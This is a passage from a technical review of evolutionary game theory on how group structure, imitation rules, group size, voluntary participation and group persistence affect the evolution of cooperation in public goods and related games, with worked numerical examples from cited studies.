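The left side is the advantage of cooperative groups in out-group comparisons, and the right side is the advantage of defectors inside a mixed group. If agents respond equally strongly to both kinds of comparison, the condition never holds, because b − c is always smaller than b. Allowing some out-group imitation is therefore not enough to make cooperation succeed. With many pairs, b = 3 and c = 1, out-group selection must be more than twice as strong as in-group selection, and with groups of ten, more than six times as strong.

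Murase and colleagues were mainly interested in repeated games, where strategies can respond to a partner's last move. They simulated 16 such strategies in a population of 120, divided either into 60 pairs or into a single group, with strong and equal selection for both kinds of imitation. With c = 1, the effect of dividing the population depended on b:

| Benefit (b) | Effect of dividing the population into small groups |
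|---|---|
| 1.5 | More cooperation |
| 3 | Less cooperation |
| 6 | No effect, full cooperation either way |

At b = 3, the single group almost always settles on win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. In pairs, this strategy is vulnerable to one that cooperates only after both players have defected. When the two meet, win-stay, lose-shift earns 0.33 per round and the other strategy earns 1.67. Two players who both use win-stay, lose-shift earn 2 each, compared with 1 each for two who use the other strategy, but this advantage in out-group comparisons is too small to make up for the loss inside mixed pairs. It would be large enough if b were above 5.

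At b = 1.5, small groups help tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. When paired with an unconditional defector, a tit-for-tat player earns as much as the defector over a long game, so it has an even chance of taking over the pair. Pairs of tit-for-tat players earn more than pairs of defectors, and other pairs copy them. A single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors about half the time if the population consists of pairs, but only 18% of the time if it is one large group.

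These simulations do not isolate the effect of imitation, because dividing the population changes both whom agents play and whom they usually copy. The results also depend on how rare mutation is. When mutation was about a hundredth as common as out-group imitation, rather than vanishingly rare, a population of 100 pairs cooperated roughly half the time at all three values of b, and less often as mutation became more frequent.

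### Copying locally but playing globally

In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025) model agents who copy only members of their own group, and find that this can stabilise cooperation. Their result seems to contradict the argument against copying groupmates.

Here, however, "group" means one of two large, permanent subpopulations, and agents copy only within their own. The groups that play the public goods game are random samples from both subpopulations combined. An agent and its role model have therefore usually played in different games, so a defector lacks the automatic advantage of c that it has over a cooperator in the same game. Each strategy earns the same average payoff in both subpopulations.

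In a compulsory public goods game, cooperators would disappear from both subpopulations if r were smaller than n, even with this restriction on imitation, because the average gap in each would be c(r/n − 1). The result of Bousseyroux and colleagues depends on a third strategy, staying out of the game for a fixed payoff. With unrestricted copying, the three strategies follow one another in endless cycles. Defectors exploit cooperators, staying out becomes more attractive than playing with defectors, and cooperation becomes advantageous again once few agents take part.

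Local copying can turn these cycles into a spiral towards a steady mix. Bousseyroux and colleagues simulated game groups of seven with r = 4 and a payoff of c for staying out, with 70% of agents in the first subpopulation. The starting mix determined the result:

| Start: first subpopulation | Start: second subpopulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% cooperators, 14% defectors, 66% staying out | 55% cooperators, 10% defectors, 35% staying out | A steady mix in each subpopulation |
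| 30% cooperators, 40% defectors, 30% staying out | 10% cooperators, 80% defectors, 10% staying out | Cycles in which each strategy in turn nearly takes over |

Starting differences have a lasting effect because each strategy's payoff is the same in both subpopulations, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows or shrinks by the same factor in each. If the ratio starts twice as high in one as in the other, it stays twice as high. A subpopulation that starts dominated by one strategy can therefore keep the system from settling down.

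Local copying can stabilise cooperation in this model, but it does not make cooperation more common. When the population settles with these parameters, it consists of about 19% cooperators, 37% defectors and 44% staying out, whatever the starting point. The cycles under unrestricted copying revolve around the same mix.

### Copying successful groups

Agents can also judge groups by their average payoff. In the 3-2-1 split of twelve agents from the earlier example, the three groups average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The group with three cooperators has the highest average, but its one defector earns 1.5, the most in the population. An agent will therefore defect if it copies the highest earner in the population, or if it chooses the group with the highest average and copies that group's highest earner. If it copies a random member of that group instead, it will cooperate with probability 75%.

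Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, compared five rules of this kind on networks of overlapping groups. The threshold for cooperation was lowest when agents favoured successful groups but copied a random member. Comparing individuals within a randomly chosen group inhibited cooperation.

*When groups attract* extends the comparison to populations with mutation. For large, sparse networks in which each agent belongs to k groups of n, it gives approximate thresholds for r above which cooperators hold more than half the population:

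| How the agent chooses a role model | Threshold for r | Threshold with k = 2, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random group, then a successful member | n | 5 |
| Successful group, then a successful member | n × (kn + k)/(kn + k + n − 1) | 3.75 |
| Successful group, then a random member | n × k/(k + n − 1) | 1.67 |

Cooperation is possible in the first row, although copying groupmates was expected to rule it out entirely. One reason is that agents here compare their total payoffs from all their groups, and an agent shares only one group with its role model. If all groups were re-formed before each comparison, the threshold would be n × k/(k − 1), or 10 in the example. It falls further to 5 because the groups are fixed, so copied strategies stay close together and cooperators have more cooperative groupmates.

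Group-biased copying also had the lowest threshold in all 24 real networks the study examined, including co-authorship and email networks. In five networks of political collaboration, the threshold averaged 10% of group size when agents chose a successful group and a random member. It averaged 85% when they chose a successful group and a successful member, and 121% when they chose only a successful member.

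The advantage depends on having several groups to compare and on agents ignoring which members of the successful group earned the most. If the whole population is a single group, choosing a successful group has no effect and agents simply copy a random member, so the share of cooperators averages one half. When agents could copy one another's imitation rules as well as strategies, cooperators tended to use the group-biased rule and defectors tended to avoid it. Even on the random networks where group-biased copying became the most common rule, its lead over the other two was usually small.

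The calculations assume weak selection, and experiments are needed to find out how often people follow such a rule. Kido and Takezawa's *Empirical evidence for the spread of cooperation through copying successful groups* reports two public goods experiments that varied players' exposure to information about cooperative out-groups. *When groups attract* cites this work as empirical support for the advantage of copying successful groups. A test of the group-biased rule itself would also have to show players what each member of the successful group earned, because players who saw that its defectors earned the most might copy the defectors instead.

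## How group size changes the share of cooperators

In the linear public goods game, group size n matters only through r/n, where r is the multiplier on contributions, so larger groups are worse for cooperators if r stays fixed. If r grows in proportion to n, the payoff gap in a very large population stays the same. Whether large groups harm cooperation therefore depends partly on whether members have to divide the benefit, as they would a pot of money, or can each enjoy all of it, as drivers do when a road is cleared.

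In the linear game, everyone ends up cooperating or everyone ends up defecting. When benefits or costs are not proportional to the number of cooperators, changing the group size can also change the kind of outcome, for example from a steady mix of cooperators and defectors to a tipping point.

### Gains from switching

Peña (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, gives a quick way to tell which kind of outcome to expect. The method counts how often an agent's gain from cooperating instead of defecting changes sign as the number of cooperating co-players rises from zero to n − 1. The number of mixed equilibria either equals the number of sign changes or is smaller by an even number.

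| Game | Sign of the gain as more co-players cooperate | Outcome in a very large population |
|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods game with r below n | always negative | everyone defects |
| Snowdrift game with n players | positive, then negative | a stable mix |
| Public good that needs every member | negative, then positive | a tipping point |
| Public good that needs several members but not all, with r below n | negative, positive, negative | a tipping point with a stable mix above it, or universal defection |

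A mix of cooperators and defectors is stable when the advantage of cooperating changes from positive to negative as cooperators become more common. Diminishing returns can produce this pattern. Perc and colleagues cite Motro's result that a mix of contributors and free-riders can be stable when contributing has a constant cost and each additional contribution adds less to the benefit.

### Sharing one task among n people

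Zheng, Yin and colleagues extended the snowdrift game to groups of any size in *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (2008). Each group has one task, such as cleaning a shared classroom. If at least one member is willing to do it, everyone receives a benefit b, and the willing members split the cost c equally. If nobody is willing, everyone gets nothing.

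In a very large population where a share x cooperates, a defector receives b unless all n − 1 of its co-players also defect. Its average payoff is

πD = b[1 − (1 − x)^(n − 1)].

A cooperator always receives b, so only its part of the cost varies. A random group pays c if it contains at least one cooperator, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)^n, and it contains nx cooperators on average. The average payoff of a cooperator is therefore

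πC = b − c[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx).

The two payoffs are equal when

nx(1 − x)^(n − 1) / [1 − (1 − x)^n] = c/b.

The left side is the probability that a group has exactly one cooperator, given that it has at least one. At equilibrium with c/b = 1/2, half of the groups that complete the task therefore rely on a single volunteer. With b = 4 and c = 2, the equation gives these results:

| Group size n | Share of cooperators | Cooperators per group | Groups that complete the task | Average payoff |
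|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1.33 | 89% | 2.67 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.33 | 83% | 2.75 |
| 5 | 26% | 1.30 | 78% | 2.80 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.28 | 75% | 2.84 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 1.26 | 72% | 2.86 |

As groups get larger, the share of cooperators falls steeply, but the average number of cooperators per group hardly changes. One cooperator is enough for a group of any size, so larger groups need a smaller share of them. More groups fail to complete the task, but the average payoff still rises slightly because one cooperator's effort benefits more people in the groups that succeed. The share of cooperators is therefore a poor measure of how well populations with different group sizes are doing.

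In groups of large size n, the share of cooperators is y/n, where y solves y/(e^y − 1) = c/b. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024) gives this formula, which corrects an earlier approximation by Zheng and colleagues. For large groups, the earlier approximation is accurate only when c is close to b. At c/b = 1/2, it gives a share of about 0.67/n, while the correct share is about 1.26/n.

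Zheng and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,000 and 5,000 agents, and the results agreed well with their exact equation. In the simulations, the revising agent and its role model each play one game, in separate random groups. If the role model earns more, the revising agent copies it with probability equal to the payoff difference divided by b. Because this rule is linear, one game per comparison is enough to reproduce the result for average payoffs.

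### When a group needs several cooperators

Some tasks need more than one volunteer. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, give the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Two drive the prey from the sides towards one or two others waiting in the middle. This kind of hunt needs at least three lionesses, and four do even better.

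The model is a public goods game with a threshold. If at least M group members contribute, the game multiplies the contributions by r and divides them equally, as usual. If fewer contribute, they lose their contributions.

The smallest case with two mixed equilibria is a boat with three people, two of whom must row. Let c = 1 and r = 2.4. An agent's gain from rowing depends on what the other two do:

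- If neither rows, rowing costs 1 and achieves nothing, so the gain is −1.
- If one rows, the agent's effort gets the boat moving. It earns 2 × 2.4/3 − 1 = 0.6 instead of nothing.
- If both row, the boat moves anyway. The agent earns 1.4 by rowing and 1.6 by sitting still, so the gain is −0.2.

With a share x of rowers in the population, these three cases have probabilities (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x². The average gain is

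πC − πD = −(1 − x)² + 0.6 × 2x(1 − x) − 0.2x² = −1 + 3.2x − 2.4x².

This is zero at x = 1/2 and x = 5/6, and positive only between them. Below one half, rowers too rarely find a second rower, so they die out. Above five sixths, too many boats already have two rowers, so sitting still has the higher payoff. A population that starts with more than half its members rowing therefore settles at 83% rowers.

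Keeping r at 2.4 and the threshold at two contributors, but changing the size of the group, gives three different kinds of result:

| Group size | Share of cooperators needed for cooperation to grow | Long-run share above that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 83% |
| 4 or more | cooperation never grows | 0% |

With two players, the game is an ordinary stag hunt. In a group of three, a free-rider can benefit from the other two, so some defectors survive. In a group of four, each contributor's return is so low that the gain from helping to reach the threshold doesn't make up for the times when a contribution is wasted or unnecessary. Cooperation could survive in groups of four only if r were at least 3.2.

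Population size also matters when it is close to group size. Pacheco and colleagues calculated when selection favors contributors in groups of ten with a threshold of five and r = 12. In a very large population, there is one tipping point, above which everyone ends up contributing. With 20 agents, selection favors contributors only when they make up about half the population. With ten agents, who all play in the same group, contributors are always at a disadvantage.

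### Two ways to average over group sizes

People rarely meet in groups of one fixed size. When sizes vary, the average size may not be enough to predict the outcome, even in the linear public goods game.

Suppose half the groups are pairs and half have eight members, so the average size is five. If a model picks a size at random and fills the group around a chosen agent, each agent plays half its games in pairs. The average of 1/n is (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.3125, and cooperation spreads if r exceeds 1/0.3125 = 3.2. If a model instead divides the whole population into these groups, only 20% of agents are in pairs, because a group of eight contains four times as many agents as a pair. The average of 1/n per agent is 0.2, and the threshold is 5, the same as if every group had five members.

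Fontanari and Santos draw the group size first and conclude that variation in size has no significant effect when payoffs are linear in the number of cooperators. This is true if r/n is the same in every group. If r is fixed, the example shows that variation can lower the threshold considerably with their way of drawing groups.

Simulations in *Effects of group size and noise on cooperation in population evolution* (2024) also favoured cooperators when group sizes varied more widely. When groups had one to five members, the population could settle at either of two levels of cooperation, depending on how many agents cooperated at the start.

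### Casual groups

Fontanari and Santos took their group sizes from a sociological model of the 1960s. It describes casual groups, such as people who walk or shop together for a while. Anyone in a group may leave and become an isolate, a person on their own. Isolates may join an existing group or another isolate. The sizes depend on the ratio κ of the joining rate to the leaving rate, and on which groups attract isolates:

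- If all groups are equally attractive, the sizes follow a Poisson distribution without the zero. This distribution fits older data on pedestrians, playgroups and shoppers.
- If a group's attraction is proportional to its size, the sizes follow a logarithmic series, which has many isolates and a few very large groups.
- If isolates join only other isolates, there are only isolates and pairs.

Agents play the n-person snowdrift game in groups. The groups form and dissolve so much faster than agents imitate one another that each agent's payoff becomes an average over all group sizes. An isolated agent also plays, earning b − c if it cooperates and does the whole job, and nothing if it defects.

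These solitary games can eliminate defectors. Take a population of cooperators with a single defector. The defector earns b whenever it has company and nothing when it is alone. If a share p1 of groups are isolates, its average payoff is b(1 − p1). Cooperators always receive b and pay c/n in a group of n. Defectors therefore cannot invade if

c × (average of 1/n) < b × p1.

Without isolates, the right side is zero and the condition can never hold, because a defector among cooperators always has someone to do its work. Isolates must also benefit from doing the task alone, which requires b to be greater than c.

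The table compares the three distributions with groups of exactly five. The last column gives the long-run share of cooperators when c/b is one half.

| Group sizes | Average size | Groups that are isolates | Defectors vanish if c/b is below | Cooperators at c/b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always five | 5 | 0% | never | 26% |
| Poisson | 5 | 3.5% | 0.13 | 33% |
| Logarithmic series | 5 | 35% | 0.67 | 100% |
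| Isolates and pairs | 1.5 | 50% | 0.67 | 100% |

When agents are either alone or in pairs, the average group size cannot exceed two, and the limit on c/b is 1/(1 + κ/4). As κ grows, almost every agent is in a pair, and the result approaches that of the ordinary snowdrift game.

In the other two cases, the average size grows without bound as κ increases. With the Poisson distribution, isolates and small groups both become extremely rare, and the share of cooperators goes to zero. With the logarithmic series, cooperation survives. When κ is very large, groups of size n are about 1/n times as common as isolates, so the average of 1/n is

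p1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = p1 × π²/6.

The share of isolates p1 then appears on both sides of the condition and cancels. Defectors vanish whenever c/b is below 6/π² (about 0.61), however large the average group becomes. A few very large groups raise the average, but isolates and small groups remain common enough relative to one another to favour cooperators. If c/b is higher, some cooperators remain, though perhaps very few. At c/b = 0.8, they make up 2.6% of the population.

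This result depends on drawing the group size before choosing its members. Fontanari and Santos also consider the case where a group's chance of providing the chosen agent is proportional to its size. Defectors then vanish only if c/b is below p1. In the logarithmic example with an average size of five, this lowers the limit on c/b from 0.67 to 0.35. The new limit goes to zero as the average size grows without bound.

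Weighting groups by size seems to describe casual groups better. In the same example, isolates make up 35% of the groups but only 7% of the people. Someone who moves freely among the groups would spend about 7% of the time alone, but the main calculation has each agent play 35% of its games alone. Isolates can eliminate defectors under both calculations, but cooperation survives in arbitrarily large groups only under the main one.

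An earlier model by Xu and Hui, which Fontanari and Santos discuss, gives every group size from one up to some maximum the same probability. With a maximum of five, defectors can vanish under the condition above if c/b is below 0.44. This threshold falls to zero as the maximum grows, so allowing isolates is not enough to protect cooperation when groups can be very large.

### Staying out of the game

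Group size can also depend on the agents' strategies. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) lets agents, called loners, stay out of a linear public goods game. The model repeatedly draws n random agents. The cooperators and defectors among them play, while the loners take a fixed payoff σ. Contributing costs 1, and σ is between 0 and r − 1, so a loner does better than a group of defectors but worse than a group of cooperators. A cooperator or defector with nobody to play with also receives σ.

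The number of players who actually take part can be much smaller than the number invited. If S agents play, contributing changes an agent's payoff by r/S − 1. With five invitations and r = 3, contributing pays in a pair, breaks even in a group of three, and loses in larger groups. The share of loners determines how often each size occurs:

| Number who play | Effect of contributing on own payoff | Probability with 20% loners | With 46% loners | With 80% loners |
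|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no game) | 0 | 0.2% | 5% | 41% |
| 2 | +0.5 | 3% | 21% | 41% |
| 3 | 0 | 15% | 37% | 15% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 41% | 29% | 3% |
| 5 | −0.4 | 41% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Average effect | | −0.25 | 0 | +0.20 |

The probabilities apply to an agent who has accepted an invitation. Cooperators earn more than defectors on average if loners make up more than 46% of the population, and less if loners make up a smaller share.

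This explains the cycle described earlier, in which defectors, loners and cooperators spread in turn. When cooperators do well in small groups, more agents join the game, so groups grow and defectors regain the advantage.

Under the replicator equation, the cycle repeats indefinitely if r is above 2. If r is 2 or less, contributing does not raise a player's own payoff even in a pair, the smallest possible game. Cooperation then appears only in brief bursts before nearly everyone stays out again.

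Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, calculated the mix around which the cycles turn. With r = 3 and σ = 1, it depends on the number of invitations as follows:

| Agents invited (n) | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 12% |

When more agents are invited to each game, more of them have to stay out before games are small enough for cooperation to be advantageous. The long-run average share of loners can be higher than the table shows, because populations that swing far from the central mix spend much of their time with nearly everyone staying out. But the ratio of cooperators to defectors, averaged over a full cycle, stays the same.

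Cooperators make up a fraction σ/(r − 1) of the agents who play, so the share of defectors among them rises as the public good becomes more productive. With five invitations, raising r from 3 to 4 leaves cooperators at about 27% of the population in the central mix but increases defectors from 27% to 53%. Over a full cycle, all three strategies earn σ on average, and when r is higher, it takes more defectors to bring the players' earnings down to that level.

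Voluntary participation therefore prevents the population from remaining in universal defection, where everyone earns nothing, but it does not make anyone better off than a loner in the long run or keep cooperation steady under the replicator equation. How the strategies oscillate depends on how agents learn. Hauert and colleagues found that the oscillations die down and the population approaches a stable mix if agents switch to whatever strategy is currently best instead of copying one another. In simulations of 5,000 agents who imitated any higher earner, the oscillations continued. According to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a 2003 experiment by Semmann and colleagues confirmed the periodic oscillations.

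### Earning less in every mixed group but more overall

When there are many loners, cooperators can spread even though they always earn less than the defectors in their own group. This is another case of Simpson's paradox, and pairs with r = 3 are enough to show it. Take eight players, half of them cooperators, in the mix of pairs that random matching produces on average:

| Pair | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
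|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 2 and 2 | none present |
| One of each | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two defectors | none present | 0 and 0 |
| Average over all pairs | 1.25 | 0.75 |

In each mixed pair, the defector earns 1 more than the cooperator. But over all pairs, cooperators earn 0.5 more on average, because half of them are in the pair that earns the most and half of the defectors are in the pair that earns nothing.

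Hauert and colleagues illustrate the paradox with two groups of ten and r = 5. One group has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn nothing, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6, although defectors earn 1 more than cooperators within each group.

Cooperators lead in both examples, but for different reasons. The pairs have an ordinary random mix, and cooperators lead because r is larger than the group size. In the groups of ten, r is smaller than the group size, and cooperators lead only because the split is so uneven, with an assortment of +0.29. In a very large population, random groups of ten would give defectors an average lead of 0.5. Voluntary participation favours cooperation as in the pairs, by making groups smaller, and does not require cooperators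 to find one another.

### Choosing between two public goods

Agents can also form smaller groups by splitting up between two public resources. In *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation* (Salahshour, 2021), each agent either cooperates or defects and also prefers one of two resources with different multipliers. The model draws random groups of ten, and the members of each group divide into two public goods games according to their preferences. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, which include a basic payoff of 1 from other activities. Offspring inherit both the strategy and the preferred resource, with occasional mutations in each.

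In one of Salahshour's examples, the multipliers are 4.4 and 2.8, both far too low to support cooperation if all ten agents play the same game. But if eight agents choose the better resource and two choose the poorer one, a contributor gets back 4.4/8 = 0.55 times its contribution at the better resource and 2.8/2 = 1.4 times its contribution at the poorer one.

Defectors tend to prefer the better resource. Cooperators are more likely than defectors to choose the poorer one, where they can earn more while defectors crowd the better one. As cooperators gather at one resource, defectors there spread, which makes the other resource more attractive to cooperators. With these multipliers and a mutation rate of 0.001, the population goes through cycles, both in the replicator equation with mutation and in simulations of 10,000 agents.

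If both multipliers are very low, defectors dominate. If they are somewhat higher, the population either ends up mostly defecting or enters a cycle, depending on its starting mix. At higher values it cycles from any starting mix, and at the highest values it settles into a steady state where most agents cooperate.

Improving the better resource can reduce cooperation. Average cooperation was highest when the two multipliers were similar, and it fell as they diverged. If one resource is much worse than the other, even a group of mostly cooperators has difficulty making it the more profitable choice, so it no longer gives cooperators a useful refuge.

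Salahshour also added a third resource with a multiplier of 3. When it was the worst of the three, very few agents chose it, but it still increased cooperation. When it was the second best, it attracted cooperators but not defectors, and almost no agents chose the worst resource unless its multiplier was close to those of the other two.

Like staying out of the game, using the second resource makes groups smaller. But a loner earns σ however many others stay out, while the payoff from the second resource rises as cooperators move there to escape defectors and falls once defectors follow them.

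## How long a randomly formed group stays together

Most of the groups described so far break up after one game. If a group stays together longer, its members' strategies can multiply inside it before the whole population mixes again. Members can also respond to what the others did in earlier rounds. Biologists studied how strategies multiply within groups in the 1960s and 1970s, during a dispute about group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because it benefits the groups whose members carry it.

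Their models use reproduction instead of imitation. An agent's payoff is its fitness, or expected number of offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy, and each generation replaces the one before.

### Three models of temporary groups

David Sloan Wilson introduced the term "trait group" in a 1975 paper, which he reprinted in his thesis (Wilson, *A Theory of Group Selection*, 1976). His example is a caterpillar, which spends its time on one or a few plants, although as a butterfly it will range over whole fields. It competes for food with a few neighbours but later mates in a much larger population. W. D. Hamilton published a similar model in the same year, and John Maynard Smith had described a longer-lasting kind of group in 1964. The three models differ in where agents compete and when groups dissolve:

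| Model | Who competes to reproduce | When the population mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's random groups | Groupmates compete to be parents, and groups with higher total fitness send out more offspring | Every generation |
| Wilson's trait groups | Everyone in the population | Every generation |
| Maynard Smith's haystacks | Groupmates compete for several generations, and then some groups send out more migrants than others | After several generations |

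*Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024) restates Hamilton's model as a public goods game. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 1. A cooperator gives up c of its own fitness and adds rc to the total fitness of its n − 1 groupmates. It gets nothing back from its own contribution, so this is strong altruism, in which helping is a net loss to the helper.

In a very large population with a share x of cooperators, everyone expects the same mix of groupmates. A cooperator's average fitness is 1 − c + rcx, and a defector's is 1 + rcx. The average over the whole population is 1 + c(r − 1)x, so the share of cooperators in the next generation is

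x′ = x(1 − c + rcx) / [1 + c(r − 1)x].

With c = 0.1, r = 3 and half the population cooperating, cooperators have a fitness of 1.05 and defectors 1.15. The cooperators' share in the next generation is 0.5 × 1.05/1.10 = 0.477, and it falls to 10% after about 23 generations. Group size does not appear in the formula, and raising r only slows the decline.

The result can change if cooperators receive an equal share of what they produce. With the same numbers and groups of two, a cooperator gives up 0.1 and gets back 0.15, which makes this weak altruism. Cooperators now have an average fitness of 1.125 and defectors 1.075, so the share of cooperators rises to 0.511. In general, the share of cooperators rises if r exceeds n, the same condition as in imitation models. Wilson reached the same conclusion for any trait that affects all groupmates equally. In random groups that last one generation,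 such a trait spreads if it raises the carrier's own fitness, even if it raises its groupmates' fitness by more.

Hamilton's and Wilson's models agree, even though only Hamilton's agents compete with their groupmates, because a group with twice the total fitness sends out twice as many offspring. A cooperator in that group has half the chance of being the parent of any one of them, so the two effects cancel. If every group sent out the same number of offspring, the share of cooperators in the weak-altruism example would fall to 0.489 instead of rising to 0.511.

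Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, show that strong altruism also fails in a finite population. Cooperation grows only if the expected assortment exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, and in a random draw the expected assortment is slightly negative.

### Mice in haystacks

Wilson describes Maynard Smith's model in a later essay, ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8*. In the model, a species of mouse lives only in haystacks. A single fertilised female settles in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population, and start again in new haystacks. Some mice carry a gene for aggressive behaviour and others a gene for docile behaviour. Aggressive mice outcompete docile ones within a haystack but slow the group's growth.

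Maynard Smith thought group selection needed special conditions. Histories of Ecology (2012), a blog, quotes three of them from his paper: groups must be isolated for a time, one or a few founders must start each group, and a group that outgrows its food supply must not immediately take over its neighbours' food.

The second condition follows from the strong assumption that a haystack with even one aggressive gene among its founders becomes entirely aggressive by the time the mice leave, as Wilson explains in *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9*. A fertilised female carries four copies of the gene, counting the two from her mate. If half of all copies in the population are docile, only one haystack in sixteen starts with four docile copies. To keep the docile share at one half, that haystack must send out 15 times as many mice as each of the others. If docile copies make up 10%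 of the population, it must send out more than 1,000 times as many.

Cooper and Wallace see no reason why mixed groups should lose their altruists so quickly. Altruists are at a disadvantage in a mixed group under any definition of altruism, but the disadvantage can be small enough for some to remain when the group breaks up. The haystack model therefore shows how hard group selection is in an extreme case, but not what happens when altruists decline gradually.

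### More than one generation together

Fletcher and Zwick (2004) found in *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups* that strong altruism can spread if random groups last for more than one generation. The cooperators' share of the population falls in the first generation but can rise by more than that in the second. Over repeated cycles of mixing and regrouping, altruism can then reach high levels.

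Pairs of founders are enough to show how this works. Suppose each founder would normally have ten offspring. A cooperator has one fewer, and its help gives its groupmates ten more between them. The offspring stay in the group and play the same game there, with each cooperator's help spread over all its groupmates. The table gives average numbers of cooperators and defectors:

| Founders | After one generation | After two generations |
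|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 38 cooperators | 722 cooperators |
| One of each | 9 cooperators, 20 defectors | 107 cooperators, 264 defectors |
| Two defectors | 20 defectors | 200 defectors |

If half the founders cooperate, a quarter of the groups start with two cooperators, half with one and a quarter with none. The share of cooperators in the whole population falls from 50% to 48.3% after one generation, then rises to 56.2% after two. If the groups mixed after every generation, the share of cooperators would fall each time.

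Strong altruism can also increase from very low numbers in this example. A rare cooperator nearly always shares its group with a defector and has nine offspring, while defectors in other groups have ten. But each of those nine offspring has 28 groupmates, eight of whom are its siblings. The siblings' help gives it 10 × 8/28 = 2.9 extra offspring, almost three times what it gives up by helping. The original cooperator has about 107 grandchildren, compared with 100 for a typical defector. Cooperators' share of the mixed group still falls, from 50% to 31% and then 29%.

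Founders meet at random, so there is no assortment at first. Reproduction then creates it, because siblings share both a strategy and a group. The effect is weaker in groups with more founders. With three founders, a rare cooperator has 99.9 grandchildren, just too few to spread. If the group stays together for a third generation, the cooperator has about 1,110 descendants, compared with 1,000 for a defector elsewhere.

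These numbers are only an illustration, but Fletcher and Zwick report that their result also holds when altruists are initially rare, when some individuals migrate between groups, when population growth is limited, and when no group may consist entirely of altruists.

Wilson's 1975 paper already contained a version of the same mechanism. He imagined insects that enter trait groups at random and lay e eggs each, and the larvae then interact. Although the mothers arrive at random, each larva has e − 1 siblings in its group. A trait can then spread even if it reduces a larva's own fitness by up to e − 1 times the benefit it gives each groupmate. With ten eggs per mother, a larva could give up nearly nine units of fitness to provide one unit to every other larva in the group.

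Santos and Szathmáry (2008), in *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, object that Fletcher and Zwick have only delayed the assortment that altruism needs. Groups are random when they form but not when later generations interact, so Hamilton's result for random groups still stands. The objection is correct, and the example above supports it, since cooperators lose in the only generation in which grouping is random. Fletcher and Zwick also accept that altruism requires assortment, but argue that assortment can arise even if altruists don't seek each other out, as long as groups last. The disagreement is largely about whether to call such groups random. Modellers can more usefully distinguish assortment when groups form from assortment when agents play.

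### When a group stays together too long

Keeping groups together longer is not always better. Cooper and Wallace simulated up to 100 groups, each with two to ten founders. Half the founders were altruists, and the benefit of altruism was two to ten times its cost. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

Without mutation, altruism took over if and only if at least one group started with only altruists. That group stayed entirely altruistic and eventually outgrew all the others. With 20 groups of five, this happens in about 47% of runs, and with 20 groups of ten, in only about 2%.

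Cooper and Wallace regard these takeovers as an artefact, because a single selfish mutant would eventually undermine such a group. With a mutation rate of 1%, altruism never took over permanently while the groups stayed isolated. In some runs its share fell, recovered to above one half and then fell again towards zero. For altruism to last, the groups had to dissolve and mix within a certain range of generations, after the altruistic groups had outgrown the rest but before selfish agents had spread inside them. This range was wider when benefits were large relative to costs and narrower when groups were large, and for some combinations it did not exist.

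If groups were repeatedly mixed at a suitable interval, altruists and selfish agents could coexist in the long run. The outcome therefore depends on how long groups stay isolated as well as on the payoffs, and simulating only one length of isolation may miss cooperation altogether.

It is unclear how these results apply to models based on imitation. A cooperator's descendants multiply in its group because reproduction makes the group grow. In a group of fixed size whose members copy only each other, cooperators earn less than their defecting groupmates, so their strategy does not spread. Keeping such groups together longer does not help successful groups spread their strategies, which requires another mechanism, such as the out-group imitation described earlier.

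### Two genetic routes to strong altruism

Two other studies obtained strong altruism in groups that last only one generation, as in Hamilton's model, by changing how agents inherit their strategies.

Santos and Szathmáry placed the gene for altruism on a chromosome with many other genes. Groups with a greater variety of these other genes had more offspring. If the altruism gene happened to sit next to a useful combination, it could spread along with that combination, which geneticists call hitchhiking. The population had 240 individuals in groups of four, and 5% were altruists at first. Each altruist gave up 0.1 units of fitness to give its groupmates 0.2 units in total.

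On its own, the altruistic gene died out in every one of more than 250,000 attempts, after 16 generations on average. With 64 other genes and moderately low recombination (the shuffling of genes between chromosomes), hitchhiking allowed it to take over in 5 of 8,652 attempts. A gene with no effect on fitness would have taken over in about 5% of attempts, or more than 400.

When recombination was rarer still, altruism could persist for a very long time without taking over. In one run with no recombination, it settled at 28% of the population as part of one of three complementary gene combinations. When recombination was frequent, altruism quickly disappeared. In a model of imitation, the nearest equivalent to rare recombination would be agents copying a role model's whole package of behaviours, including ones that lower their payoff.

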